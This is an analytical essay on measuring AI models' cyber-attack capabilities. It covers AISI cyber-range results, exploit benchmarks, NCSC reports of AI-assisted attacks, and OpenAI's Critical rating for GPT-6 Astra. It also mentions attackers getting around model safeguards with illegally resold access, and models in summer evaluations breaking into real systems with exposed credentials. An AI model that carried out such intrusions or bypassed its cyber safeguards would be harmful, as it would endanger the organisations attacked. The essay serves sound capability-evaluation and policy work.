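Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into, provide some evidence about longer attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network.

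Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The results were:

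| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Without human help, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. These tests cover much more of an attack than ExploitBench does, including the search for an attack path.

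The cyber range leaves out some of the difficult parts of a real attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching, so the range provides little evidence about evasion, and that a setup error allowed more initial access than AISI intended.

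Zero Energy is also a single target. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies with 95% confidence that its success rate on this network is above 78%. More runs would narrow that range, but AISI would have to test other hardened networks to learn whether the result generalizes.

### Whether exploit scores predicted the jump

Astra had beaten Sol on every exploit test. Its success rate was 1.4 times Sol's on ExploitGym and 3.4 times Sol's less restricted score on the newer V8 bugs. A reader of those scores would have expected Astra to do better on Zero Energy, but would have had much more trouble predicting that it would succeed on every attempt when Sol had succeeded on none.

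The most similar test gave even less warning. On Irregular's short network-attack tasks, Sol scored 94% and Astra 100%.

A long attack can turn a small difference like that into a large one. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If a model had a 94% chance of completing each step and couldn't retry, it would complete all 32 only 14% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it would succeed 85% of the time. Real agents can retry, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why a test of short tasks can be nearly useless for predicting success on a long one.

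AISI was surprised too. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." But AISI had been working on the range for months, so it may have formed that expectation before Astra's exploit scores came out.

Exploit scores would have misled readers in the opposite direction on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, but the two were nearly level on the network. gentic.news reports that Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports 3 successes for GPT-5.5. A later version of Mythos succeeded in 6, but with so few attempts, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be luck. A weakly defended network probably has easier ways in than the exploits Mythos excels at.

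Earlier exploit results did predict later ones. In May, Lee and Brumley took the gap between Mythos and the public models as a sign of what public models could soon do, and Astra's perfect score in September showed they were right about V8.

### Attacks reported in late 2026

Reports of real attacks avoid the artificial conditions of a test, but they make it hard to isolate the effect of AI. The NCSC's findings changed over the autumn. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had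 risen markedly since September.

These statements can both be true. Victims may take weeks to report an incident. Attackers could also be using AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than the total. Because some AI-assisted attacks would have happened anyway, counting them doesn't measure uplift.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers paired automated hacking software, originally meant for authorized security tests, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The attackers did gain speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost. In *The impact of AI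 on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

A hard exploit benchmark gives only partial information about harm. The number of victims is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one works, and the benchmark provides some information about that chance. If a cheap model lets a gang attack ten times as many companies with half the success rate, the gang gets five times as many victims, even though the model might score zero on V8.

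The four cheapest models in ExploitBench's main test, all under $7 a run, gained control inside the sandbox on at most three bugs and never escaped it. Newer cheap models are surely better, but even at the time, those scores would have been a poor reason to dismiss the risk from cheap models.

Strong models don't always rely on sophisticated exploits. During security evaluations over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

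OpenAI released Astra in early September, the same month from which the NCSC dates the rise in attacks. The NCSC's emphasis on cheap open models suggests that the rise had a different cause, but a chart of V8 scores against attacks would make Astra look responsible. A test that reflected these attacks would use cheap models on poorly maintained systems and measure successful attacks per dollar.

### The evidence behind a "Critical" rating

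AI companies have to decide on safeguards before anyone can count the attacks. OpenAI does this with its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets levels for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention.
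- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. On September 1 it concluded that Astra was. The published results that bear on the decision, including some that came later, cover these targets:

| Test | Targets | Result for Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
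| ExploitBench | V8 | code execution on all 41 old bugs |
| Newer V8 bugs | V8 | 39.0%, with two zero-days found along the way |
| OpenAI's expert-led tests | one hardened browser, one hardened operating system | complete exploit chains from zero-days on both |
| Irregular's tests | a range of real systems | many successes, none on fully hardened targets |
| Zero Energy (December) | one hardened, simulated network | solved in all 11 completed runs |

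The first condition requires "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's announcement describes successes on two or three, depending on whether the unnamed browser is Chrome, which contains V8. OpenAI also used private benchmarks, so it may have had broader evidence than it published. The condition rules out human intervention, but the announcement doesn't specify how much the experts helped in the expert-led tests.

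A small test could fill this gap. If OpenAI picked five hardened systems at random and Astra exploited all five, OpenAI could say with 95% confidence that Astra can exploit more than half of such systems. If it tested only two and Astra exploited both, it could say only that Astra can exploit more than 22%. Ranking models of similar ability takes hundreds of tasks, but showing that one model passes a threshold can take far fewer if it succeeds nearly every time. The difficulty is choosing the systems fairly, since a company will tend to test the ones its experts know.

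Zero Energy bears on the second condition because the models had to find their own way through a network with defences in place. AISI considers the results to support the Critical rating for both Astra models, but they came three months after OpenAI's decision and from a network without defenders. On the published evidence, OpenAI's rating was reasonable, though it went beyond what its tests had directly shown, and later evidence has mostly supported it.

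### What a success and a failure each establish

There is a good case for acting on narrow evidence. A model that takes over V8 through a new flaw has shown that it can do so, and V8 is in enough browsers for that to be dangerous even if the model fails at everything else. Lee and Brumley call GPT-5.5's one escape from the V8 sandbox "an existence proof rather than a deployed-rate estimate". That may be enough for a company deciding whether to add safeguards, because waiting for proof across many targets could mean releasing the model before the proof arrives.

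Failure on one target is much weaker evidence of safety. The model may have stopped early, had a poor scaffold or run out of turns, and attackers can choose easier targets. GPT-5.5 failed to take over V8 through any of the bugs in ExploitBench's main test, yet it solved 120 ExploitGym tasks and completed The Last Ones.

How much a failure should reassure us depends on the claim. Suppose we start out thinking that each of the claims below is 50% likely, and then see the model pass or fail a V8 test. The chances of passing are invented:

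| Claim about the model | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It can exploit many hardened programs | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| It would greatly help ordinary criminals | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

A model's failure to exploit V8 is fairly good evidence that it can't exploit many hardened programs, because a model that could would usually manage V8 as well. It is very weak evidence that the model can't help ordinary criminals, because many models could help them without being able to exploit V8. Anyone who cites a failed test as evidence of safety should therefore be able to estimate how often a dangerous model would also fail it.

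Acting on a single success has drawbacks. The success might come from a memorized exploit or an easier flaw, so testers should confirm it on a new bug first. Precautions also hinder defenders. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, limited access to its advanced cyber abilities, and expected its safeguards to interrupt legitimate security work more than it wanted. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the company can relax the restrictions later, but a permanent ban would need broader evidence.

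### Judging a sample claim

Take the claim "GPT-6 Astra exploited every bug in ExploitBench, so releasing it will let ransomware gangs break into far more companies." (Ransomware gangs lock up a victim's data and demand payment.)

The claim is about the released model, but OpenAI's cyber scores for Astra come from a version with special access. The public version refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions, and it has further filters behind those refusals. Some gangs may still get through, but nobody has published an estimate of how many.

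According to the NCSC, attackers are already succeeding with cheap models against familiar weaknesses, so Astra would help gangs most against companies whose defences currently keep them out. Zero Energy is better evidence of that benefit than ExploitBench, because Astra got through a hardened network in every completed run. But nobody was actively defending the network, and Astra was no better than Sol at evasion in Irregular's tests.

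"Far more companies" is an unsupported claim about the size of the uplift, because no trial or attack data compares gangs using Astra with gangs using what they had before. A version that fits the evidence would be: "Without its safeguards, Astra could probably help a ransomware gang break into some well-defended networks that the gang can't break into now."
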